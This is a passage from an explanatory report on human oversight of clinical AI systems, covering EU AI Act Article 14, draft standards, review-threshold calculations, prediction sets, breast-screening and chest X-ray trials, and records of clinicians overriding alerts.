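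| (e) Intervene, or stop in a safe state | Faulty update triples the number of false alerts | 30 minutes | Stop function (provider); decision to stop (senior clinician on call) | Timed night drill; model off and manual rounds under way within 30 minutes |

The test for (b) goes further than the law, which requires only awareness of the bias. The hospital can learn more about what happens to patients from a catch rate that drops towards morning, though fatigue may be as much to blame as trust in the model.

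### The draft European standard

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing the technical standards for high-risk systems. The standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3 ("pr" marks a draft), was a late addition. ISS (2026), the Serbian standards institute, registered it as a new project on 11 March 2026, when its scope still included transparency. DIN published the draft on 7 August and took comments until 7 October.

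Its table of contents divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. On the ward, these would presumably mean a weekly meeting about missed patients, a nurse answering alerts, and someone watching all the scores live.

The clauses before these categories place oversight within risk management. Their headings cover risk scenarios, the reaction timeframe, the selection of measures, overload and conflict, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Later headings separate awareness of automation bias from testing for it, and treat disregard, override, reverse and the move to a safe state as four distinct functions. Another group of clauses covers measures that the provider leaves to the deployer.

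This structure suggests the drafters regard time and workload as part of the design, which Article 14 does not spell out. But a heading such as "Reaction timeframe" could introduce either a fixed limit or an instruction to choose one. Numbers specific to a hospital ward seem unlikely in either case. *AI trustworthiness framework*, the entry for the same draft from the British standards body BSI, describes the document as not specific to any sector and mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

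No result of the enquiry appears to be public. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, lists only a quality management standard as published, with the rest still under development. To speed up the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft with a positive enquiry result can skip the formal vote. Comments from the enquiry then wait for the next version. If the oversight standard takes that route, a flaw that nurses or hospitals reported in September could remain in the first edition. The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy, and in late November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

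A published standard has no legal effect under the Act until the European Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first checks that the standard accurately reflects the law. Once the standard is listed, systems that conform to it are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. ISO/IEC DIS 42105, a separate international draft that appears in DIN's *Information technology* (2025), offers guidance on the same subject.

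### Spain's insulin pump

Spain's AI supervision agency has published a non-binding guide to Article 14 for use until the standards are ready (AESIA, 2025). It came out of a Spanish pilot for testing AI under regulators' supervision, and one of its two running examples is a smart insulin pump. The system collects a patient's blood values and proposes the next dose. A doctor validates or adjusts the dose, and the patient then loads it into the pump and administers it. In the failure scenario, a faulty device misreads the patient's blood values, the system proposes an unsuitable dose, no doctor checks it, and the patient takes it.

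Several of the guide's measures are concrete. The provider builds a "forced error" mode that deliberately proposes wrong doses, and the deployer uses it before release and in training. The doctor has to spot each wrong dose, mark it as an error and enter the right one. The mode works only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real dosing error. In live use, the system records both the dose it proposed and the dose the doctor chose. It also needs a way to be switched off immediately, whatever its level of autonomy.

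Of the seven steps, the guide supplies the clause, the scenario, the measure, most of the owners and some of the evidence. It gives no reaction times, sample sizes or pass marks. A doctor could satisfy its description of the test by catching one absurd dose in one attempt or 59 out of 60 subtle errors. The guide also doesn't specify how long a proposed dose may wait at night or what the patient should do in the meantime. A testable version might give the doctor 30 minutes to respond, give the patient a written fallback plan in case nobody does, and require doctors to catch at least 57 of 60 doses wrong by more than 20%.

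AESIA's general advice on autonomy is also stricter than the law. AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action in high-risk uses, even when there are many, and advises against on-the-loop oversight because harm may be hard to reverse. That suits the slow pump in its example, but commercial automated insulin systems typically adjust the background dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and no doctor could approve each change. People have to oversee these systems through preset dose limits, alarms and later review. The draft standard's clause on infeasible real-time intervention may be meant for cases like this.

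### What a night-shift clinician needs

A nurse who catches an error in an afternoon test can still miss the same error at four in the morning. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) help to explain why in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. Drawing on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, they argue that an overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to be effective.

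Causal power is the ability to change what happens. On the night shift, the cancel button has to work, and the response team has to act on what the nurse decides. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the person influence. A cancel button is a pseudo-option if the team comes even when the nurse cancels. Too little time can also deprive the nurse of influence, as it does for the third alert in a batch.

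The nurse also needs epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to recognise the risk and to know which action would reduce it. The nurse needs to know that surgery raises heart rate and that the latest blood result is nine hours old, but doesn't have to understand the model's formula. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) covers understanding the output and never mentions the inputs. On a ward, an experienced nurse would often notice a problem in the inputs.

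Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it through. Exhaustion and boredom both undermine it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. A nurse ten hours into a shift may have the right button and the right information and still not take in the alert. More training would do little to prevent that, but a shorter turn at the screen or a second person might help.

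Fitting intentions, the least familiar condition, means that the overseer has to want to reduce the risk. Working conditions can discourage this. Letting a doubtful call go out is easier if the nurse must file a report after every override, while cancelling it is easier if the response team complains about false calls. Holding staff accountable can make them more attentive but also more reluctant to depart from the system's output. Spadacini's rule that clinicians can override without extra paperwork makes sense for this reason.

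According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk. So a hospital cannot fairly blame a nurse for missing an error if it made the nurse the overseer without the power, knowledge or rest to do the job. They also find that fitting intentions have little direct equivalent in Article 14, so a control built from the legal text alone will probably overlook them. A vendor's laboratory test could miss problems with both intentions and exhaustion, because these depend largely on how the hospital organises its work.

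The four conditions are more useful for diagnosing a weak control than for certifying a good one. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. Their analysis is conceptual, and they acknowledge that some of the links between working conditions and effectiveness still need empirical research. They note that courts will have to decide whether oversight was effective, even where a provider followed a technical standard.

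### Checklists and trials

A hospital or an auditor can use a checklist or an experiment to test whether human oversight meets legal requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two. A checklist would cover things such as whether the overseer has received adequate training and whether there is a stop button. In an experiment, overseers would monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect and correct its errors.

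Checklists are cheap, auditors already know how to use them, and they work well for facts that someone can confirm by looking, such as whether the rota names an overseer for every shift. But the invented ward could tick every box on training, buttons and authority, and the nurse could still run out of time whenever three alerts arrive together. Lengthening the list has limited benefit, because one could keep adding items about skills, shift length or screen design indefinitely. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, a hospital could justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

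Experiments can measure whether oversight works, but they require people who know how to design and interpret studies of human behaviour, and a small clinic is unlikely to employ them. Results from one ward may not apply to another, and it is unclear how often to repeat the work after a model update or a change of staff. Some requirements also lack a right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so a trial cannot just count the unfair outputs that a nurse caught.

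Another weakness of simulations is that nurses who know they are being tested will probably concentrate harder than they would on an ordinary night. A good result is therefore closer to an upper limit than an average. A poor result is more informative, because performance on the ward is unlikely to be better.

The testing still looks like a small addition to the work of oversight. Suppose 20 nurses each spend two hours on simulated alerts every quarter. At three minutes per alert, each round would cover about 800 alerts. About 240 of these would be true, a much larger sample than the 40 true alerts in one day, though answers from the same nurse are not fully independent. This would take 160 hours of nurses' time a year, compared with roughly 2,460 hours spent reviewing real alerts. The ward would also have to pay for expert help with the design, but it could share that cost with other wards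 that use the same system.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. That approach would miss the ward's problem, because its checklist would give a clear but wrong result. Risk is a better basis for deciding when to run an experiment. A hospital could use a checklist for every control and run experiments only on those where a slow or mistaken response could seriously harm a patient, repeating them when the model, the staffing or the number of alerts changes substantially.

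## Choosing which cases a person must review

The simulated tests on the invented ward allow about three minutes per alert, enough to judge a case at the screen. A bedside review, in which the nurse examines the patient and reads the notes, might take eight. At that pace, the ward's 135 daily alerts need 18 hours of staff time, more than two full nursing shifts. Reviewing all 1,000 scores, including the 865 that raised no alert, would take 133 hours, or about 17 shifts. Nurses who hurry catch fewer errors, and a long run of false alerts makes staff slower to respond to the next one. The hospital therefore has to leave some outputs unreviewed, and it needs a way to choose which ones.

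### A rule for when to review

Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *r* the catch rate, *L* the harm of an uncorrected error and *c* the cost of a review. A review prevents harm only if the output is wrong and the reviewer notices, so on average it saves *p* × *r* × *L*. Ignoring wrongful overrides for now, the hospital should review when that saving exceeds the cost, which means when

*p* > *c* / (*rL*)

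Suppose the burden of one review is 1 unit and the harm from an error is 50 units. If reviewers catch half of all errors, a case should be reviewed when its chance of error exceeds 1 / (0.5 × 50), or 4%. This threshold falls to 2.2% if reviewers catch 90% of errors and rises to 20% if they catch 10%. If they catch only 2%, the threshold is 100% and no review is worthwhile. By this rule, a hospital that finds its reviewers missing most errors should order fewer reviews or make each one better.

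Reviewers also spoil some correct outputs. If *w* is the wrongful override rate and both kinds of error do the same harm, a review costs *c* plus (1 − *p*) × *w* × *L*, and the threshold becomes

*p* > (*c* + *wL*) / ((*r* + *w*)*L*)

With *c* = 1 and *L* = 50, the thresholds are:

| Catch rate | No wrongful overrides | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 15% | 23% | 34% |
| 50% | 4% | 8% | 13% | 20% |
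| 90% | 2% | 4% | 7% | 12% |

When reviewers catch 50% of errors, a wrongful override rate of 5% triples the threshold. Even if reviews cost nothing, they would do more harm than good whenever *p* was below 9%.

On the ward, missing a deteriorating patient does far more harm than calling the response team unnecessarily. Suppose an unnecessary call takes as much staff time as five reviews. The nurse who cancelled 66 false calls and 4 true ones saved the equivalent of 330 reviews, but the checking took 135 reviews, leaving a net saving of 195. That saving outweighs the harm to the four missed patients only if missing one patient is less serious than losing the time for about 49 reviews, or six and a half hours of nursing. Few hospitals would value a missed deterioration so low. On these figures, the ward would do better to send the team to every alert, or to let the nurse cancel only the alerts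 with the lowest scores.

The rule may identify more worthwhile reviews than the staff can manage. The hospital can then rank cases by the harm a review is expected to prevent and work down the list until time runs out. A person has to set *L*, because an algorithm can't decide how many hours of nursing time are worth spending to avoid missing one patient.

### Estimating the chance that an output is wrong

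A calibrated model provides *p* directly. If a model is calibrated, about 6% of the patients it scores at 6% deteriorate. A score of 6% that triggers no alert therefore has a 6% chance of being a miss, and an alert at a score of 30% has a 70% chance of being false.

Raw scores are often not calibrated. Spadacini corrects them with isotonic regression, which uses past outcomes to convert each raw score into a probability without ever giving a higher score a lower probability. Spadacini then measures the remaining error with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed rates across groups of patients with similar predicted risk. Large groups dominate that average. If the predictions are off by 1 percentage point for 950 patients and by 20 points for the other 50, the expected calibration error is only about 2 points, although the decision to review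 may be hardest for those 50.

Some developers show clinicians an estimate of the AI's reliability. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes one such tool for mammograms, presented at a radiology conference in December, which had a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%. In ordinary screening, calling every mammogram normal would be right more than 99% of the time, so the test must have included a far higher proportion of cancers than a screening programme would see. The figures are therefore little help in estimating how many cases the tool would send for a closer look in routine use.

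### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible answers instead of a single probability. Spadacini uses it with a coverage level of 90%, meaning that the set should contain the true answer for nine patients in ten. In its basic form it works as follows:

1. Take past patients whose outcomes are known and whose records did not go into training.
2. For each, subtract from 1 the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A large result means that the outcome was a surprise.
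3. Find the cut-off below which 90% of these results fall (with a small correction for the size of the sample).
4. For a new patient, keep every answer whose result would fall within the cut-off.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the set can contain "yes", "no", both or neither. If it contains both, neither answer can be ruled out at the chosen level, and the case goes to a person. An empty set should also send the case to a person.

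The basic version can fail badly when the outcome is rare. On the invented ward, a set containing only "will stay stable" for all 1,000 patients would be correct for 950 of them. That is 95% coverage, better than promised, yet the sets would be wrong for every patient who deteriorates. The usual remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each outcome. Suppose that 90% of past patients who deteriorated had scored at least 8%, and 90% of those who stayed stable had scored no more than 15%, the level at which the ward's model raises an alert. The ward's patients then divide like this:

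| Risk score | Answers in the set | Patients | Will deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8% | Stable | 820 | 5 |
| 8% to 15% | Both | 45 | 5 |
| Above 15% | Deteriorate | 135 | 40 |

Nurses would need six hours a day to review the 45 patients in the middle row. None of these patients triggered an alert, but five (11%) will deteriorate, well above the 4% threshold. Wrongful overrides matter less here because at worst they send the team to a stable patient. If nurses catch half of the five, the ward finds two or three more deteriorating patients a day, in a third of the time it would take to review every alert.

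Prediction sets are easy to misread. All 135 patients in the table's bottom row have a set containing only "deteriorate", but 95 of them will stay stable. The method guarantees that the set will contain the right answer for 90% of the patients who deteriorate and 90% of those who don't. This doesn't mean that a single-answer set is right 90% of the time, so the ward still needs a calibrated probability to apply the review rule.

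The 90% coverage is also an average across patients, not a guarantee for any particular patient. Coverage could be 93% for 900 general patients and 63% for 100 transplant patients, and the average would still be 90%. A hospital with enough past transplant patients could set separate cut-offs for that group, but not for each individual.

The coverage guarantee also depends on new patients resembling the past patients used to set the cut-offs, so drift can break it. If scores shift downwards, the cut-offs stay at 8% and 15%, and coverage falls without any visible sign in the prediction sets. Detecting drift needs separate monitoring, because each set comes from the same score as the prediction, and an unfamiliar patient can receive a very low score and a confident set. For the same reason, prediction sets are not a reliable signal of whether the model is handling familiar cases, although Spadacini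 presents them as one.

Thresholds set on earlier images have already failed to carry over to new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes running Google's mammography system on 9,266 cases at 12 National Health Service (NHS) sites, without affecting anyone's care. The new images differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the thresholds. If the system had been deciding which scans people read, the original thresholds would have sent them the wrong number.

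### Models trained to defer

A model can also learn when to refer a case to a person instead of answering "yes" or "no". Training penalises the model's errors, the person's errors on referred cases, and each referral itself. It therefore requires records of what clinicians decided on many of the training cases.

The advantage over a simple uncertainty threshold is that *r* differs from case to case. A blurred X-ray may be as hard for the radiologist as for the model, in which case referring it takes the radiologist's time without improving the answer. A model trained to defer would tend to refer the cases that people handle better than it does. But what it learns is specific to the clinicians in the records and may become outdated when they leave or change how they work. If both the person and the model are likely to be wrong, the patient needs a further test, but the model can recommend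 one only if developers include that option in its training.

### Errors made with confidence

Five of the ward's patients will deteriorate despite scoring below 8%. No threshold based on the model's uncertainty will send them to a nurse, because the model's output for them is not uncertain. Reviewing everyone in their group to find them would take 109 hours a day. At a catch rate of 50%, this would be worthwhile only if avoiding one missed patient justified more than 328 reviews.

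These patients need triggers that do not depend on the score, such as missing or old laboratory results, a type of patient absent from the training data, or concern from a nurse or relative. The direct call to the response team, which needs no alert, serves the same purpose. These triggers will also miss some patients, but for different reasons than the model does.

### The MASAI trial: one reader or two

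The best evidence on selective review comes from breast screening. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, although more than 99% of the women screened have no cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI score could be used to choose which mammograms needed a second reader.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scoring 10, about 7%, went to two. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and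 above, the system also marked suspicious areas, but it hid these marks until the radiologist had finished a first look. The 342 examinations that the software failed to analyse went to standard double reading, which is a simple example of a safe state.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They reported on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

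| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and its radiologists found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false positives. Its interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The result still met the trial's goal of showing that the rate was not more than 20% higher.

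That result is a firmer test than the rise in sensitivity, because sensitivity goes up even if some of the additional cancers would never have made the woman ill. Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. The low-grade kind, which is most likely to be harmless, did not increase.

The radiologists did not always follow the AI. It labelled 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and the radiologists were told to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9%. Hernström and colleagues also designed the trial to use people's tendency to be influenced by a score. They wanted radiologists to be slower to recall women with low scores and more alert to cancer in women with high scores.

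MASAI is strong evidence that a hospital can concentrate second readings on a small group of patients without making screening worse. But the AI both allocated the readers and helped them find cancers, and the trial can't separate the two effects, so a programme that copied only the allocation might find fewer cancers. The trial also can't show how many more cancers a second reader would have found among the examinations that scored 1 to 9. All the sites used mammography machines from one manufacturer, and most of the 16 radiologists were experienced. Every woman still had at least one human reader, so the trial did not test reading by AI alone.

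### PRAIM: normal tags and a safety net

The German study PRAIM was larger and closer to everyday practice, but it was not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each examination and chose whether to use software from Vara, a company that took part in the research.

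The software used decision referral, which issues a judgement only where the model is confident. It tagged the least suspicious examinations, about 57%, as normal. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% to be normal, a "safety net" warning appeared and marked the suspicious area. The remaining examinations carried no AI judgement. In an earlier test on stored mammograms, reported by AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, decision referral had a sensitivity of 89.8%, compared with 87.2% for the average unaided radiologist and 84.6% for the AI alone. It also had the highest specificity of the three.

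In PRAIM, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled about the same proportion of women. The two features show how much the value of a review varies between cases. The safety net displayed 2,233 warnings, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or one for every 11 warnings. Among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal in the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers, or one in about 7,700. At the average reading time of 39 seconds, one radiologist would spend 84 hours on normal-tagged examinations for each cancer found. Those readings also led to 1,885 recalls of women who turned out not to have cancer, about 94 for every cancer found.

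The 20 cancers are confident errors by the AI, and there were probably more. In the comparison group, where neither radiologist reported in the AI viewer, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI had classed as normal. That is 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 in the AI group. Seeing the tag may have made some radiologists less careful, but the counts are small and the radiologists chose which examinations to read with the software, so the difference could have other causes.

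That freedom of choice is PRAIM's main weakness. Some radiologists read the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the groups differed from the start. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving most weight to examinations that were about as likely to be in either group. The correction had a large effect. Before the correction, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and the recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000). Afterwards, the recall rate was slightly lower with AI (37.4 against 38.3). The study's checks support the correction, but a randomised trial like MASAI would not have needed it.

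Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations. Reading workload would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. Because data on interval cancers were not yet available, the calculation counts only cancers that radiologists found at screening and leaves out any that both the AI and the readers missed.

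### Adding reviews where the AI disagrees

In Aberdeen, the GEMINI study took the opposite approach, adding reviews to normal double reading. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, had the AI check 10,889 women's mammograms. In 1,345 cases it suggested a recall when the two readers had not, and radiologists looked again. They recalled 55 of these women and found 11 cancers. Most of the additional reviews took less than 30 seconds. The timed reviews took at most about 18 hours in total, so even if three radiologists took part in each, they spent less than five hours of staff time per cancer found. PRAIM's figure was much higher, at 84 hours of a single reader's time, though the systems and programmes differ too much for an exact comparison.

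The study also simulated ways to reduce the number of readings. In one, the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that the woman did not need to return. At a suitable threshold, this would have cut the workload by 37% and still found every cancer that routine reading found. A different arrangement would have saved 44% but missed one of those cancers. Combining the 37% version with the additional reviews would save 31% if one radiologist settled each disputed case, but only 19% if three did. A figure for time saved is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold and staffing it is based on. The simulations also assume that radiologists would read the same way if the AI were the second reader in practice.

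About one in ten examinations were outside the AI's intended use, so the AI did not read them. A coding error kept the images of another 4,992 women from reaching it. A hospital that cuts its staff to match the projected saving would have nobody to read those scans.

These studies are hard to combine. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled three prospective studies, including MASAI, and estimated 13% higher detection with AI, but it advises against using that figure because the studies were designed to answer different questions. A much larger British trial, now under way, will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites to test whether software can replace the second reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

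### Clearing normal scans without a reader

The Spanish study AITIC used the same software as MASAI. Its registry entry, CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, describes a plan for radiologists to read only examinations that scored above 7. In MASAI, examinations that scored 1 to 7 still had one reader.

The results came out in March 2026. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the study compared both methods on 31,301 women. Partly autonomous reading reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, so about seven more women had to come back for tests for every additional cancer found. Both increases came from conventional mammograms, while the rates for tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional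 type of mammogram, stayed about the same.

Because all the women also had standard double reading, none of them depended on the AI's clearance alone. That made the study safe to run and allowed a direct comparison on the same scans. But it also means AITIC can't show how radiologists would perform after months of seeing only the more suspicious third of examinations, with nobody checking the rest. The researchers, quoted in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, want automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI before any programme stops reading normal scans. A radiologist would normally notice a badly positioned image, but wouldn't see it if the AI had already cleared the scan.

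Researchers have tried the same idea on chest X-rays. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies in which AI separated normal X-rays from abnormal ones. Combined sensitivity was 97.8%, and the review concludes that such systems are ready for clinical practice. The individual studies are less reassuring. The table uses the review's counts for four of them:

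| Country and patients | X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays per 1,000 cleared | Share of all abnormal X-rays missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, general population | 54.8% | 0.9 | 0.1% |
| United Arab Emirates, visa applicants | 71.5% | 0.8 | 3.8% |
| India, general population | 99.8% | 1.0 | 33% |
| Netherlands, hospital patients | 53.0% | 20 | 8% |

In both the Russian and Indian studies, about 1 in 1,000 cleared X-rays was wrongly cleared, so the review rule would treat the two systems alike. But the Indian system missed a third of all abnormal X-rays. Very few X-rays in that study were abnormal, so clearing almost all of them still produced a low error rate. Before a hospital lets a system clear scans, it needs to set limits on both the error rate among cleared scans and the share of abnormal scans missed. The Dutch result is a reason not to apply findings from healthy populations to hospital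 patients, who are much more likely to be ill.

Only two of the 11 studies were prospective, and Vasilev led the larger one, the Russian study in the table. It lists no false positives and classes 45% of the X-rays as abnormal, although the review gives the usual range as 1% to 20%. The study may have counted every X-ray that the AI held back as abnormal, in which case its perfect specificity means little. The review rated five of the 11 studies as having a high risk of bias, so the evidence is a weak basis for calling the technology ready.

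*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* finds that the United Kingdom has no established framework for deciding who is accountable when an AI clears an X-ray that shows disease.

A programme that stops having radiologists read normal scans could still have them read a random sample. For chest X-rays with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten errors, enough to notice if the rate doubled. For mammograms at the rate in PRAIM's comparison group, a sample of the same size would contain about two cancers that a radiologist could find. Checking that sample might reveal a sudden breakdown but not a gradual decline, which would become visible only as interval cancers appeared over the following two years.

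## Overrides and the records of human decisions

A person who receives a case can accept the system's output, replace it or leave it unanswered. The hospital can later find out which of these happened, and whether it was the right choice, only if the software kept a record. Most measurements of these responses come from rule-based alerts, such as warnings about drug doses, which hospitals have used for far longer than machine learning. Both kinds of system interrupt doctors in much the same way, although a doctor can usually check a fixed rule more easily than a risk score.

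### Ignoring, overriding and reversing

A nurse who does not respond to an alert leaves no record of a decision. The nurse may have judged the alert false, been busy with another patient or never looked at the screen. The interface therefore needs to record when the alert appeared and on whose screen, and to send the alert to a second person if nobody responds within a set time.

Overriding is a deliberate choice, so the interface needs a way to enter an override and a message confirming that it worked. If the output is a proposed dose, the doctor also needs somewhere to enter a different one. To let the doctor reverse an output, the screen has to list what the system has started and who has acted on it. For example, if a nurse has already drawn up an antibiotic, deleting the order may not stop the nurse from giving it unless someone tells them.

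Some systems also let clinicians postpone an alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied an alert that recommended blood pressure treatment for patients with kidney disease, as part of a randomised trial in 15 American primary care clinics. Doctors postponed 14.6% of the 1,243 alerts by choosing "remind me next visit", and in a tenth of those cases postponed the alert again.

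Published figures often merge these actions. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) count a Mayo Clinic alert as overridden if staff did not accept or acknowledge it, which groups considered refusals with unread messages. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023. The other 87% could include alerts for patients whom staff were already treating for sepsis.

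### Whether to ask for a reason

Under Spadacini's rule against extra paperwork, a tired clinician has no reason to accept a doubtful alert just to avoid a form. The rule also saves about 48 minutes of nursing time a day, assuming 95 dismissals and 30 seconds to write a reason for each.

Evidence from Shanghai suggests that friction of this kind has a large effect. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, examined 123,914 prescriptions that a rule-based checker flagged at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital. The checker stopped 1% of these prescriptions when it only showed a reminder, 54% when doctors had to revise the prescription or write down a reason for keeping it, and 97% when they had to revise it. The hospital did not assign these levels at random and presumably kept the strictest for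 the clearest errors, so the added friction cannot account for the whole difference. The study also counts every stopped prescription as a success, even if the flag was wrong and the same pressure pushed a doctor to change a good prescription.

An override is hard to learn from if staff don't record a reason. If nurses on the invented ward dismiss 20 alerts and choose "recent surgery" for 15 of them, the hospital knows what to fix. Without the reasons, it has to reopen the patients' notes. At the Mayo Clinic, dashboards showed which alerts staff overrode but not why, so Al Wahsh and colleagues asked a panel of more than 30 experts. Staff overrode one alert, a reminder to check the patient's home medicines, 99% of the time. It appeared when doctors opened the medicines list before the pharmacists had finished their part.

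But compulsory reasons can be poor data. The alert that Samal and colleagues studied appeared when a doctor opened a patient's chart, and it would not close until the doctor accepted it, postponed it or gave a reason for overriding it. For 88% of the overrides, doctors picked a reason saying they would later repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Those answers may be true, but they are the quickest way to close the alert. One free-text comment was just "x". Postponing required no reason, which may be why some doctors did it repeatedly. In four cases, a doctor appears to have prescribed a drug by mistake through the alert.

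The most useful answers were among the 98 free-text comments. Several described a past reaction to the recommended drug, including dangerous swelling and anaphylaxis. Such a reaction is a clear reason to override the alert and a sign that the alert's logic was incomplete.

It is probably best to let the override take effect at once and then offer a few one-tap reasons that the clinician can skip. The ward could ask for a fuller explanation of a random one in ten overrides, or about 285 a month. A compulsory reason makes more sense for rare alerts where a wrong override could kill someone. Even there the evidence is thin. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes the idea as feasible in single-site studies.

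### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose clinicians dismiss 95 of the ward's 135 daily alerts, an override rate of 70%. If those are exactly the 95 false alerts, all 40 deteriorating patients with an alert still get a call. If clinicians dismiss alerts at random, they will dismiss about 28 of the 40 true ones.

The override rate combines the catch rate, *r*, and the wrongful override rate, *w*. True alerts make up 30% of the ward's alerts and false ones 70%, so

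override rate = 0.30*w* + 0.70*r*

An override rate of 70% is consistent with *r* = 100% and *w* = 0%, where clinicians dismiss every false alert and no true ones. It is also consistent with *r* = *w* = 70%, where they dismiss alerts at random, and with *r* = 58% and *w* = 100%, where they dismiss every true alert. The override rate alone therefore cannot determine both *r* and *w*. The calculation also leaves out the overrides that may matter most, when a nurse calls the team to a patient whom the model scored as safe.

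A high override rate can be reasonable if the model raises many false alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested a model on 31,951 hospital stays and found a positive predictive value of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. Staff could therefore override 85% of those alerts without dismissing a true one.

Recently measured override rates vary widely, depending on the circumstances. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* provides the figures for drug-gene alerts, in this case warnings that a patient's genes may slow the breakdown of common painkillers.

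| Alerts | Override rate | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic, the 11 alerts with most overrides (Al Wahsh and colleagues) | 95% | Several reached staff at the wrong moment |
| Mayo Clinic, other interruptive alerts | 75% | Includes alerts that staff ignored |
| Flagged prescriptions, Shanghai (Tang and colleagues) | 67% | 99% for reminders, 3% where revision was compulsory |
| Blood pressure in kidney disease (Samal and colleagues) | 60% | Doctors postponed another 15% |
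| Drug-gene alerts for painkillers | 37% | 60% if the patient had a record of earlier use, 4% if not |

Someone who has taken a drug before without trouble is a better candidate for it, so the painkiller figures suggest that doctors were using information about the patient, though they do not prove that the doctors were right.

An override can also hide an alert's influence. In the blood pressure trial, doctors who saw the alert took the kind of action it recommended more often than doctors who did not (49.9% versus 34.6%). Some apparently overrode the alert and placed the order later. A hospital that judged the alert by its override rate might have withdrawn it even though it worked.

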